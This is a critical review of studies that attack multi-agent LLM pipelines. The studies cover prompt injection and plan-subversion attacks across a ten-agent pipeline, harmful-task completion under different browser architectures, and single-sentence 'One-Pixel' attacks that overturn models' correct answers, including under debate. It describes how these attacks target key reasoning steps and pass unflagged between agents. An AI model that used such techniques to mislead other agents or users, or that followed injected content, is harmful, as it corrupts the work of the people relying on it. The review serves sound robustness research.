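In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline of ten agents, including a planner, two researchers, a coder and several reviewers. They based four attacks on mistakes that agents had made in runs with no attacker, such as accepting another agent's result without checking it. This is a good reason to think the attacks are realistic. They then ran the pipeline on GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5.

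Clean accuracy was 0.80, and every attack lowered it substantially. The recovery rate was at most 0.22. This appears to be the share of successful attacks after which the pipeline still got the task right using only its own reviewers, so it isn't comparable with the recovery fractions above. GPT-5-mini was more accurate than the other models without an attack but less robust under one.

The paper can't support a ranking of the four attacks. It calls prompt injection the most effective, with success rates of 0.61 to 0.72, but reports higher rates, 0.76 to 0.86, for the other three. It also defines success differently across attacks. Prompt injection succeeds if it passes through at least two agents unflagged, while an attack on the plan succeeds if the agents follow less than half of the plan.

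The number of tasks is also uncertain. The paper reports 20, but 20 tasks with three models, four attacks and three variants would make 720 attacked runs, and the paper reports 1,080. Both that total and the reported number of clean runs fit 30 tasks. Even with 30 tasks, an accuracy of 0.80 for one model has a margin of error of about 14 points.

Bappy and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends on the architecture and not on the model, because success rates differed more between attacks than between models. But they tested only one architecture, so their results don't show how a different one would change vulnerability. Hagag and colleagues varied both the architecture and the model, and found that the model mattered a great deal. Llama 70B completed 42% of harmful tasks in a browser star with two specialists, while GPT-5.4 never exceeded 3% in any browser design.

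### Newer models and misleading evidence

GPT-5.4 also completed none of the harmful coding tasks, but the One-Pixel experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that stronger models won't solve the problem. Adding one sentence meant to overturn a right answer succeeded for 63.6% of GPT-5.4's right answers on medical questions and 36.6% on code vulnerabilities. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't necessarily help it judge evidence.

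The 18 models each answered 1,000 questions of each kind. These are simple averages over the models in each group, with up to ten attempts per question.

| | Medical: right at first | Medical: overturned | Code: right at first | Code: overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (three models) | 70% | 55% | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 (three models) | 70% | 63% | 66% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 (two models) | 76% | 54% | 70% | 50% |
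| Open-weight models (ten) | 65% | 67% | 54% | 93% |

Newer GPT models got more questions right, but they weren't consistently harder to mislead. Training for longer reasoning didn't reliably help either. On medical questions, the share of right answers lost was 21 to 28 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 models than for Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

The 93% for open-weight models is less alarming than it looks, and the medical results are better evidence. Half of the code samples are vulnerable, so guessing scores 50%. If a model that scores 54% either knows the answer or guesses at random, about 84% of its right answers are lucky guesses, which are easy to overturn.

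The attack works partly because it targets an important step in the reasoning. In a matched control with GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of answers overturned was 22 percentage points lower when the sentence was about a less important step. The attacker also doesn't need to test its sentences on the target. When it had to choose one sentence without feedback, it still overturned 27% of the medical answers that GPT-5.6 Terra, the most accurate model on those questions, had got right.

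Hu and colleagues then had three different models debate after reading the misleading sentence. They chose questions that all three had answered correctly before the attack and where the sentence had misled Luna. Half the teams began with a right decision and half with a wrong one. Debate turned 23.7% of the right decisions wrong and only 4.7% of the wrong ones right, so the error rate rose from 50.0% to 59.5%.

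The experiment's design set the 50% starting point, so neither error rate estimates how often real teams fail. The two conversion rates are more useful. If they stayed the same for other mixes of teams, debate would reduce errors only when more than 83% of teams started out wrong.

This conflicts with the earlier experiments on false passages, where debate often helped when all three agents had read the misinformation. One possible reason is that agents can expose a false claim by comparing it with what they know. The One-Pixel attacker tries to write true sentences that only make the evidence seem weaker than it is, so the agents have no false statement to find. But the earlier study compared debates with independent answers, while this one compares the same teams before and after debate, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.
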